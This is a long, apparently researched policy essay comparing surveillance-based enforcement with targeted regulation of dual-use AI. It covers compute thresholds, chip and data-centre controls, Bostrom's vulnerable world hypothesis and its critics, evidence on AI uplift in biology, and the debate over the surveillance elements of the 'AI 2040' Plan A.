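# Surveillance-Based Enforcement and Targeted Regulation of Dual-Use AI

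## What is to be controlled, and what counts as surveillance

Dual-use AI refers to AI models and supporting hardware that serve civilian purposes but can also cause serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or a thief break into them. A model trained in biology might help design a vaccine or a pathogen. Governments that want to limit the harm have two broad approaches. Surveillance-based enforcement means continuously collecting information about many people or machines, most of them under no suspicion, and acting on what is found. Targeted regulation means placing duties or bans on a defined set of actors, products or uses, and collecting information only about that set. People who argue about AI policy disagree over whether targeted regulation can limit the harm well enough, and over how much surveillance would reduce privacy and freedom. Understanding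 their disagreement requires knowing what AI physically consists of, who holds the components, and how many there are.

### Older dual-use goods

The term "dual-use" comes from export control. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Brussels think tank CFG, takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and sensitive goods that 42 countries recognise. Under that definition, dual-use items, including software, have both civilian and military uses. Other definitions are broader. One American rule on pathogen research also counts threats to public health, crops and the environment. AI needs a definition at least that broad, because a criminal gang with no military ties can shut down a hospital's network.

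The older controls apply to physical goods. An exporter applies for a licence, officials grant or refuse it, and customs officers can inspect the shipment. This system suits software poorly. CFG points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union's export regulation cover software for developing weapons but exempt software that is "generally available to the public", so it is unclear how they would treat a general-purpose AI model that anyone can download.

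AI is partly software and partly hardware, which are very different to control. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Copying the file costs almost nothing, and a thief can take a copy while the owner keeps the original. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares controlling such files with the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Nobody can copy a chip that way. It sits in one place, and while one customer is using its capacity, no one else can use it.

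### From the chip to the user

"Compute" is the usual shorthand for the computing power used to make and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, industrial buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. AI developers often don't own these buildings. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the industry. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from compute providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

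Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions, and inference runs the finished model to get answers or actions. The usual measure of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, that it uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, is then the car's speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports that the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports. A developer can calculate this total before training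 starts, which matters for a law that requires advance notice.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties begin. Lawmakers in several places have adopted one. The reasoning is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models are more likely to be dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because training compute is a rough guide to risk and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

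Running a copy of a model (inference) takes much less hardware than training one. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Scout, a model that fits on a single H100 in compressed form. Meta has also published Scout's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter. Once others have downloaded a model's parameters, its developer has no practical way to recall them.

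Rules can apply at four points along this chain. A government can license chip makers' sales or require built-in features such as location verification, which checks that a chip is in the country its licence names. It can require data centre owners to report large jobs, or impose a know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish who is renting the machines and report suspicious customers. It can require developers to test models, guard the weights and report accidents. It can also punish users for misuse after the fact, or have someone watch for misuse beforehand. The number of parties grows along the chain, from a handful of chip makers to the roughly one billion users that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's products alone. The information also becomes more personal, since a user's questions to a chatbot may reveal far more about someone's private life than a chip maker's order book does.

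### Why compute attracts regulators

The standard case for regulating AI through hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They name four properties of compute that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the building needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, while nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Finally, very few firms make the chips. When the paper appeared, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch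 firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all AI computing power still depends on one chip foundry in Taiwan.

These properties are strongest for large training runs and weaken quickly for smaller ones. Sastry and colleagues concede that some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are on it. They also expect compute to become somewhat less governable each year, as algorithms need fewer operations for the same result and developers get better at splitting one run across several sites. But they argue that the most capable models of any given year will still need the most compute, so a regulator concerned with the frontier can still monitor a small number of developers.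 That holds as long as extra compute keeps improving models. It is less help to a regulator worried about an ability that was at the frontier three years ago and now runs on modest hardware.

### How many chips a threshold means

To estimate how many parties a threshold would oblige someone to watch, suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is realistic for an H100 in a large cluster, where chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other. Meta reports 3.9 × 10^14 per chip on 32,000 GPUs while training Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model. At the assumed rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP works out as follows.

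- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days.
- Over 90 days, that takes about 32,000 chips.

The hardware needed to reach the threshold falls in proportion to the threshold, so a tenfold cut means a tenth of the hardware. The last column below shows how long the same run would take on 300 H100s, the top of the range that CFG reports for several American universities.

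| Training run | Chip-days | Chips needed for 90 days | Time on 300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 32,000 | 26 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 3,200 | 2.6 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2,900 | 32 | 10 days |

At 10^26, the university is clearly excluded. A cluster of 32,000 H100s draws about 41 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 32,000 American homes, and few organisations can pay for or hide one. At 10^25, the load is about 4 megawatts, which could pass for an ordinary factory's.

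The actual counts of models fit this. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. By about the middle of that year, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly known models over 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out 22 more. The 33 came from only a dozen developers, so a regulator at that time would have had few known developers to cover above the lower threshold.

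The list won't stay short if the threshold is fixed. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The hardware already exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents (a unit that converts other chips into H100s by their peak speed) were running at the end of 2025, and 32,000 is one five-hundredth of that. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at that date, which leaves several million H100-equivalents with other owners.

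Two complications affect who has to be watched. First, the H100 is ageing. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times its peak performance, by the conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so around 14,000 of them might do the work of 32,000 H100s. A rule written as a number of chips would soon be out of date, a problem that a rule written in FLOP would avoid. Second, chip-days are interchangeable. A developer can use 16,000 chips for 180 days, or rent 8,000 from each of four providers. In the second case, no single provider would see a run of 10^26 FLOP, and someone would have to add up the records of all four to detect it.

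The table includes its bottom row because of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that it surpassed human performance at that task with fewer than 10^23 operations. They warn that a rule strict enough to stop dangerous models of that size would also stop harmless ones. A university department can afford thirty-two chips, and Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. If the danger comes only with scale, a regulator can leave nearly everyone alone. If small specialised models can be dangerous too, the regulator must either extend surveillance to much smaller amounts of computing or find some other point at which to act.

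### Four questions to ask of any scheme

The definitions of surveillance-based enforcement and targeted regulation are clear enough, but the labels are hard to apply because one scheme can fit both. For example, a know-your-customer (KYC) duty on compute providers that applies only to customers renting thousands of chips looks like targeted regulation because it covers a defined set of actors. It also looks like surveillance because it runs all the time and covers customers whom nobody suspects of anything. Supporters and opponents can each pick the label they prefer. It is more useful to ask what a scheme does, and four questions cover most of that.

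1. Who is watched? The answer might be twelve developers, every renter of a data centre, or everyone with a laptop.
2. What does the watcher collect? The possible answers go up in steps: that a cluster exists, where it is, how many chips it has and for how long they run, what type of work they do, and finally the content, meaning the data, the code or a user's messages.
3. Does the collection go on always, or only once there is a suspicion?
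4. Who holds the information, and under what authorisation? A civil regulator who needs a judge's order is a different matter from an intelligence service with a standing right to search.

The steps in the second question matter because an operator can learn a good deal below the top step. Heim and colleagues explain that data-centre operators already see how many chips a customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic passes through. A cluster doing inference needs constant traffic to serve its customers, while a cluster in training usually reads data stored on site. An operator can use such signs to attempt workload classification, which means inferring the type of work without reading the content. Heim and colleagues want KYC checks to cover only direct purchasers of large amounts of compute, which answers the first question. They also want limits on what regulators may request, and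 judicial review, which address the second and fourth questions.

Two invented schemes show how much the answers can differ. Under the first, the Register, a company that plans a training run above 10^26 FLOP files one form with a civil regulator, stating the site, the number of chips and the dates. The regulator may ask for more only with evidence of a breach and a court order, may not pass the form to the police without another order, and must destroy it after five years. At most a few dozen companies would ever file a form, and nobody else would notice the scheme.

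Under the second, the Universal Log, every chip able to run an AI model, including graphics cards in home computers, reports its location and its work to a security ministry once a minute. Every chatbot company sends the ministry a copy of every message. Officials search the archive without a warrant and keep it permanently. The collection covers billions of people, includes content as well as other data, and never stops.

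These two are easy to tell apart without a definition, but harder cases arise because a legislature can change one answer and leave the other three as they were. If it lowers the Register's threshold to 10^23 FLOP, university departments have to register too, though they still report only a site, a number and some dates. If it keeps the threshold at 10^26 but lets the regulator read the training data at any time, the Register covers the same few dozen companies, but anyone whose emails or medical records are in that data now has a reason to care.

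## The philosophical argument that some technologies would require mass surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) described a scheme more intrusive than the Universal Log, in which everyone would wear a camera around their neck, and argued that a civilisation with bad luck in its inventions might not survive without it. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, was writing about technology in general and mentioned AI only a few times. His argument still matters for dual-use AI, because if AI is the kind of technology he had in mind, a regulator who watches only a dozen companies would miss the people who pose the danger.

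### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things. Most of the balls so far have been white (good for people), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise technology policy.

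To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

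This is more plausible than it sounds, because the energy in a bomb is cheap. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calculates that electricity with the energy of a kilotonne of TNT costs about $50,000 wholesale. The bomb's material is the expensive part, but nobody in 1933 could have been sure it would be.

In the rewritten history, Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but he can't persuade them without explaining why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he wins over President Roosevelt, and the government closes every physics department. The dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, some would guess correctly, and scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. The government could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and shards of glass would remain on the ground for decades.

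Then extortionists, nihilists and people who want to see what happens start destroying cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the authorities respond with paid informants, raids on homes and constant digital monitoring. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and the survivors fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

### The hypothesis and four kinds of danger

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.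 The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and has three features.

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, so states often fail to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are involved.
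3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He sorts the possible black balls into four types, and surveillance of ordinary people helps with some much more than with others.

| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation | Would watching citizens help? |
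|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people with destructive motives and cheap means | Yes, and it may be the only general remedy |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed | Powerful states that gain by attacking | Doubtful, and it could make matters worse |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage for ordinary gain | Seldom, since officials can usually punish offenders afterwards |
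| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | Nobody on purpose | No, because there is no plot to uncover |

The case for mass surveillance therefore rests mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities. A technology counts only if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would qualify. If they could make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, it would qualify, because only one group would have to succeed.

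The share of willing people can also be tiny. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and can't be deterred. One in a million would be about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Several hundred of them could destroy civilisation by each destroying a city, without coordinating.

### Why milder remedies fail in general

Bostrom considers the obvious alternatives and finds each useful against some dangers but inadequate as a general solution. Secrecy delays others from making the same discovery but doesn't prevent it. Restricting materials fails when they are widely available. Deterrence works on people who mind being caught, but some of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, wouldn't mind. More caution by one laboratory achieves little if a less cautious one follows. He thinks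 a halt to all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be catastrophic.

The word "general" matters here because some dangerous technologies can be controlled without watching everyone. Restricting materials has worked fairly well for real nuclear weapons, for example. Nielsen repeats a claim by Ted Taylor, an American weapons designer, that a crude bomb needs about a dozen kilos of plutonium oxide, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. Governments control the plutonium, so nobody needs to watch every hardware store customer. This is targeted regulation, and it depends on one essential ingredient being scarce. People who want to regulate AI through chips hope that compute can be a similar ingredient.

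Where no such ingredient exists, preventive policing seems to be the only option left. States would have to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom says this is feasible only if the preparations take long enough, are visible enough and look different enough from innocent activity. He doesn't claim that every black ball would meet these conditions, but he thinks existing technology, if fully used, could plausibly deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

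He also argues that waiting for a real black ball to appear before building the surveillance system could be too late. A laboratory could publish a paper one week, and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next. There might be only days or hours of warning, while a reliable system would take years to build. So he considers building one in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, though he admits that this creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

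### A camera around every neck

His "High-tech Panopticon" illustrates what such a system might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces.

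The scheme has some safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of possible uses. In another note he mentions a partial version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.

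He says that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That is true only if world GDP per person is above $14,000. In 2019 it was roughly $11,400 at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost about 1.2 per cent of world GDP. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, GDP per person was roughly $17,500, and the cost would have been 0.8 per cent. By 2025 GDP per person at market rates had risen to about $14,000, but American prices had also risen by about a quarter, so a system costing $140 in 2019 dollars would still have taken about 1.2 per cent.

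Cameras and chips sell at world prices, so their cost is better measured at market exchange rates, while officers' wages are local and better measured by purchasing power. The claim is roughly right on either measure. But the share of output required would be much higher than average in poor countries. A country that produces $1,000 per person would have to spend 14 per cent of its output, or get a richer country to pay.

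The $140 figure itself is harder to defend, since Bostrom offers it as an example and gives no breakdown. A monitoring desk staffed day and night needs about five employees. If each costs $11,400 a year, the desk costs $57,000, and one desk for every 400 people would use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for equipment. The figure therefore holds only if the software very rarely needs a human to check what it flags, which depends on how often it raises false alarms. Bostrom also expects the system to save money overall, by nearly eliminating many crimes and cutting the cost of police, courts and prisons, but this too assumes that it works as intended.

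### What the retellings leave out

Futurism's *Big Brother*, a news report on Bostrom's talk at a TED conference, said he argues that government mass surveillance "will be necessary" to stop a technology from destroying humanity. His argument depends on his hypothesis being true, a condition the report omits. He calls whether the hypothesis is true an open question, though he also thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false.

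He also acknowledges that surveillance has drawbacks. He says almost nothing about them for most of the article because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that they are weak. He does mention that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people bland and guarded. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks overall, but he concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour stronger surveillance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

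He also recommends starting with targeted measures. For biology, these include background checks on laboratory staff, know-your-customer rules for suppliers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He says such measures give partial, possibly temporary protection against a limited set of black balls. Although he made the best-known argument for universal surveillance, he largely agrees with advocates of targeted regulation about the dangers that people can already name.

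In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković criticises Bostrom's policies but defends him on this point, arguing that the measures grow more severe only as the threat does. The misreading does have some basis. Bostrom states flatly in his summary for policymakers that a general capacity to deal with black balls of this type would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which readers who already believe in the black balls will take as a recommendation.

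### Would it be needed, and would it work?

Many critics reply that measures short of mass surveillance would be enough. Catherine Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) lists several, including bans on some research, limits on publication, controls on materials and psychological screening of people with dangerous access. These are sensible ideas, but they don't fully answer the argument, because Bostrom counts something as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely in a world with ordinary policing. If licensing laboratories were enough to deal with a technology, he would call it a grey ball. This makes his conclusion harder to refute but less informative, since it now depends on whether any technology meets the definition.

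Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the rival view that it's extremely unlikely anyone will find capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He held this view implicitly for most of his life and now doubts it. To show how a vulnerable world could look safe, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain thinly coated in oxide. The inhabitants have never seen fire. Then a chemist learns enough to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and the sand burns, perhaps everywhere. (Nielsen says he has done only basic checks on the chemistry.) However many harmless inventions the inhabitants had made before, they would have had no warning. The example is a good reason to take the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't show how probable that hypothesis is.

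Surveillance may also fail to stop the worst cases. Suppose 8,000 people each make one attempt, and the police have an independent 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If each attempt is a bombing that would destroy one city, fewer than one succeeds on average. But if the weapon is a pathogen that needs only one release, the police must stop all 8,000 attempts, and the chance of that is 0.9999^8,000, or about 45 per cent, so even a system far better than any real police force would more likely than not fail. The system would also have to cover every country, which is why Bostrom pairs policing with global governance. For such a pathogen, he says it would be unacceptable for even one state to opt out, including on grounds of a constitutional right to privacy.

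The best reply is that 55 per cent is better than near-certain disaster, and that nobody has to rely on surveillance alone. Brewer would also prefer several overlapping defences, but she worries that governments with a system that looks nearly perfect would neglect their other defences.

Defensive technology could remove the need for surveillance. Cheap vaccines or better masks, for example, would reduce the harm from an engineered virus without requiring people to wear cameras. Nielsen notes that the danger of a technology depends on what surrounds it, just as fire is much easier to deal with where there are fire engines and fire-resistant materials. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes good and affordable enough, and he wants inventors to work on protective technologies first.

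His doubt is about lasting vulnerabilities, where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon. Delivery is also a problem, because an attacker only has to release a virus once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Inventing both on the same day would still leave a dangerous gap. Defence looks most promising where it can spread as fast as the attack, as a software patch sometimes can.

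Ćirković wants to deal with the problem earlier. He objects that drawing balls at random is a poor model of invention, because technologies build on one another. He thinks researchers could map the possible technologies in advance and steer away from the dangerous regions. But a map that marked the black balls would also help anyone who wanted to find one. Nielsen suspects that in some cases knowing that a destructive technology is possible is nearly enough to bring it about.

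### How many people want to destroy the world?

Brewer thinks few people want to cause mass destruction, and that their motives and abilities matter. Some violent groups want it as a means to something else, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. Fewer want it for its own sake, and she expects those people to be less well connected and less competent. She also points out that some very bad acts already look feasible but have not happened.

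Bostrom has two replies. The first is that some people do want to cause mass destruction: Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The second is that even halving the number of such people would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one willing person, a hundred or 10,000 to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges between 1 and 10,000. Halving the number of willing people covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one range, so it would remove only about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent, of the risk. Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10 per cent.

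This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to solve the problem by reducing extremism, but a weaker one to Brewer's point about competence. The risk comes from people who have both the motive and the means, and if the two rarely go together, an estimate of one in a million may be much too high.

### Could surveillance be the catastrophe?

A government that can see everything can also suppress any opposition, possibly forever. Brewer starts from a best case in which good people run an effective, democratic, worldwide surveillance system, and still expects it to discourage free thought and eccentricity. She then removes the assumptions one at a time. Without good people in charge, the system could keep a tyrant in power, and anyone who wanted to do great harm would have a reason to seek a job running it.

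Ćirković adds that surveillance might create the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which creeping totalitarianism radicalises more people, which then seems to justify more policing. But his main example comes from a novel, and he has no data on how many people surveillance radicalises. Bostrom's arithmetic also applies when the number of would-be destroyers rises. If surveillance doubled that number, the risk would rise by only about 7.5 per cent, so the effect would have to be many times larger to cancel the benefit of a good system.

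The danger of tyranny is harder to answer. Let *v* be the chance that a Type-1 vulnerability opens this century, *r* the share of that danger which the system removes, and *t* the chance that the system causes an equally terrible tyranny that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Considering only these factors, the system is worth having only if *v* × *r* is greater than *t*. If *r* is a half, *t* has to stay below 5 per cent when *v* is 10 per cent, and below half a per cent when *v* is 1 per cent. The lower limit is a demanding one for an institution that films everybody. People who agree on every step of the argument can reach opposite conclusions because they estimate these numbers differently, and nobody has good evidence for any of them.

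Bostrom suggests two ways to keep *t* low. One is to begin a careful project in calm times, which might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. The other is to design the system with "structured transparency", so that it runs only if several independent parties agree and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. He concedes that it is uncertain whether anyone would achieve this in practice.

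Nielsen is more repelled by the panopticon and suspects there are other solutions, but he takes the design problem seriously. He asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He finds some hope in Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet has done him little harm. But Apple, as he more or less says himself, can't arrest him, whereas a freedom officer could. He doesn't have a design yet.

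### Does AI put the means in everyone's hands?

How far this argument applies to AI depends largely on whether AI gives dangerous skills to people who want to do harm. Most people can't make a pathogen, and most of those who can don't want to kill anyone. A chatbot that could coach any angry person through the laboratory work would come close to a Type-1 vulnerability.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers ran it because large language models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests, which don't show whether a beginner can do the work by hand. Some of the novices could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Of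 the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without.

The groups were about the same size, and four people succeeded with AI compared with five without it, so the difference isn't meaningful. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists, but it can't exclude a smaller effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and the upper end would nearly double a novice's chance of success.

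Newer models are more capable, and developers have been less reassuring about how much these models can help people who already have skills. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), a safety report published with the models, warns that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two findings are compatible because the warning concerns a different group of people, and a developer's judgement of its own product is weaker evidence than a trial.

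Neither of them describes easy nukes. If AI mainly helps people who already have training, money and a laboratory, the dangerous group is small, and it has to buy equipment and materials from suppliers who can check their customers. Bostrom says that while a new technology still takes expertise and special equipment, closer screening of laboratory staff could noticeably reduce the risk and allow time for other measures. His clearest AI example is instead a Type-2a danger, a race to build superintelligent machines in which the leading developer must either launch before its system is safe or lose to someone more reckless. That danger calls for agreements among a few powerful actors and inspections of them, and surveillance of every citizen would contribute very little.

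His point about timing still applies, since an ability that needs an expert and a frontier model this year may need neither in a few years. But in this field, researchers could get some warning by repeating the trial with each new generation of models and using more volunteers. A sharp rise in the number of novices who finish would be a sign that a Type-1 vulnerability was opening. Researchers would have to work faster, because the results for the mid-2025 models came out in February 2026, after developers had already moved on to newer ones.

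## The dispute over whether limits on AI chips amount to a surveillance state

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for stopping the kind of AI race that Bostrom feared. The plan, which its six authors call Plan A, describes a 2029 deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. The authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expect an unchecked race to end either in human extinction or in a tiny group holding irreversible power, and they meant the plan to prevent both.

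Much of the reaction was about surveillance. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worked on the plan, reports that several people called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", but doesn't name them. His reply on Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, argues that the rules are ordinary industrial regulation. That fairly describes most of the rules he lists, but he leaves out the one that worries some critics most.

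### What Plan A would require

Alexander summarises the demands roughly as follows.

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy AI chips also register and accept inspections, and they need further permission to resell the chips.
- Data centres that house the chips register, accept inspections and show that they are very secure against cyber-attack.
- Data centres that train AI models enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. Someone must also be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
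- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. Cruder kill switches would do until the software is ready.
- After 2030, neither country lets big companies train new open-weight models. Nobody searches for copies of the old ones.

The remote halt exists because neither country trusts the other. AI Futures Project calls the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Either government could cripple the other's data centres, but only by accepting the loss of its own.

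*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, describes a further measure, optical taps on data centres that would give governments physical access to inference in plain text. Plan A includes "zero data retention", under which an AI company doesn't store what its customers type, but according to the critique, the plan caps this at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a probabilistic version of the guarantee, and 100 billion with no guarantee.

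If all three allowances were full, 99.9 per cent of the capacity would carry no promise of privacy, and the full promise would cover one part in a million. For the roughly one billion people who use OpenAI's products, 100,000 chips would be one for every 10,000 users. Much of the remaining capacity would presumably do industrial work rather than answer personal questions. But Plan A predicts that nearly everything will run on AI by then, including businesses and election campaigns, so industrial work would include a lot that people now keep private.

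The four questions to ask of any scheme get very different answers for the two halves of the plan.

| | Rules on chips and training | Monitoring of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched? | Chip makers, large buyers, data centres, developers | Potentially everyone who uses an AI model |
| What does the watcher collect? | Locations, training runs, training code | Potentially the text of requests and answers |
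| Does it go on always? | Yes | Yes |
| Who holds the information? | Regulators in both countries and, for much of it, the public | Governments, with few stated limits |

The rules on chips and training look like a larger version of the Register, the invented scheme in which a few dozen companies file a form. Inference monitoring is more like the Universal Log, although it takes place in data centres and not on home computers.

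### What the critics fear

The harshest reaction from a named critic comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Naam accepts that the plan is well intentioned but says its proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' speech and prohibit unreasonable searches. He calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism".

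Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes a more detailed argument, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a rebuttal from the plan's side, reprints almost in full. Krier says that state machinery enabled past horrors more often than commerce did. He thinks the authors worry so much about companies gaining power that they would hand governments the tools for deep repression. He also says the plan's checks are meant to detect defection from the deal, when they should also prevent officials from abusing it. He does find one passage in an appendix that suggests courts as a "backstop" for regulators, but this is a thin safeguard for a system of this size.

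The rebuttal is that the American government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. On this view, the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see now.

This argument works for training code, because a company that trains a model to favour its owners will find that harder to hide if more people inspect the code. It doesn't work for private messages, where giving a second government access makes matters worse. It also equates a power that officials would have to make an effort to use with one that runs all the time. As a reader objected under the rebuttal, a government that tries such things today uses up a lot of political capital and may lose in court. A tap would let it avoid most of those difficulties.

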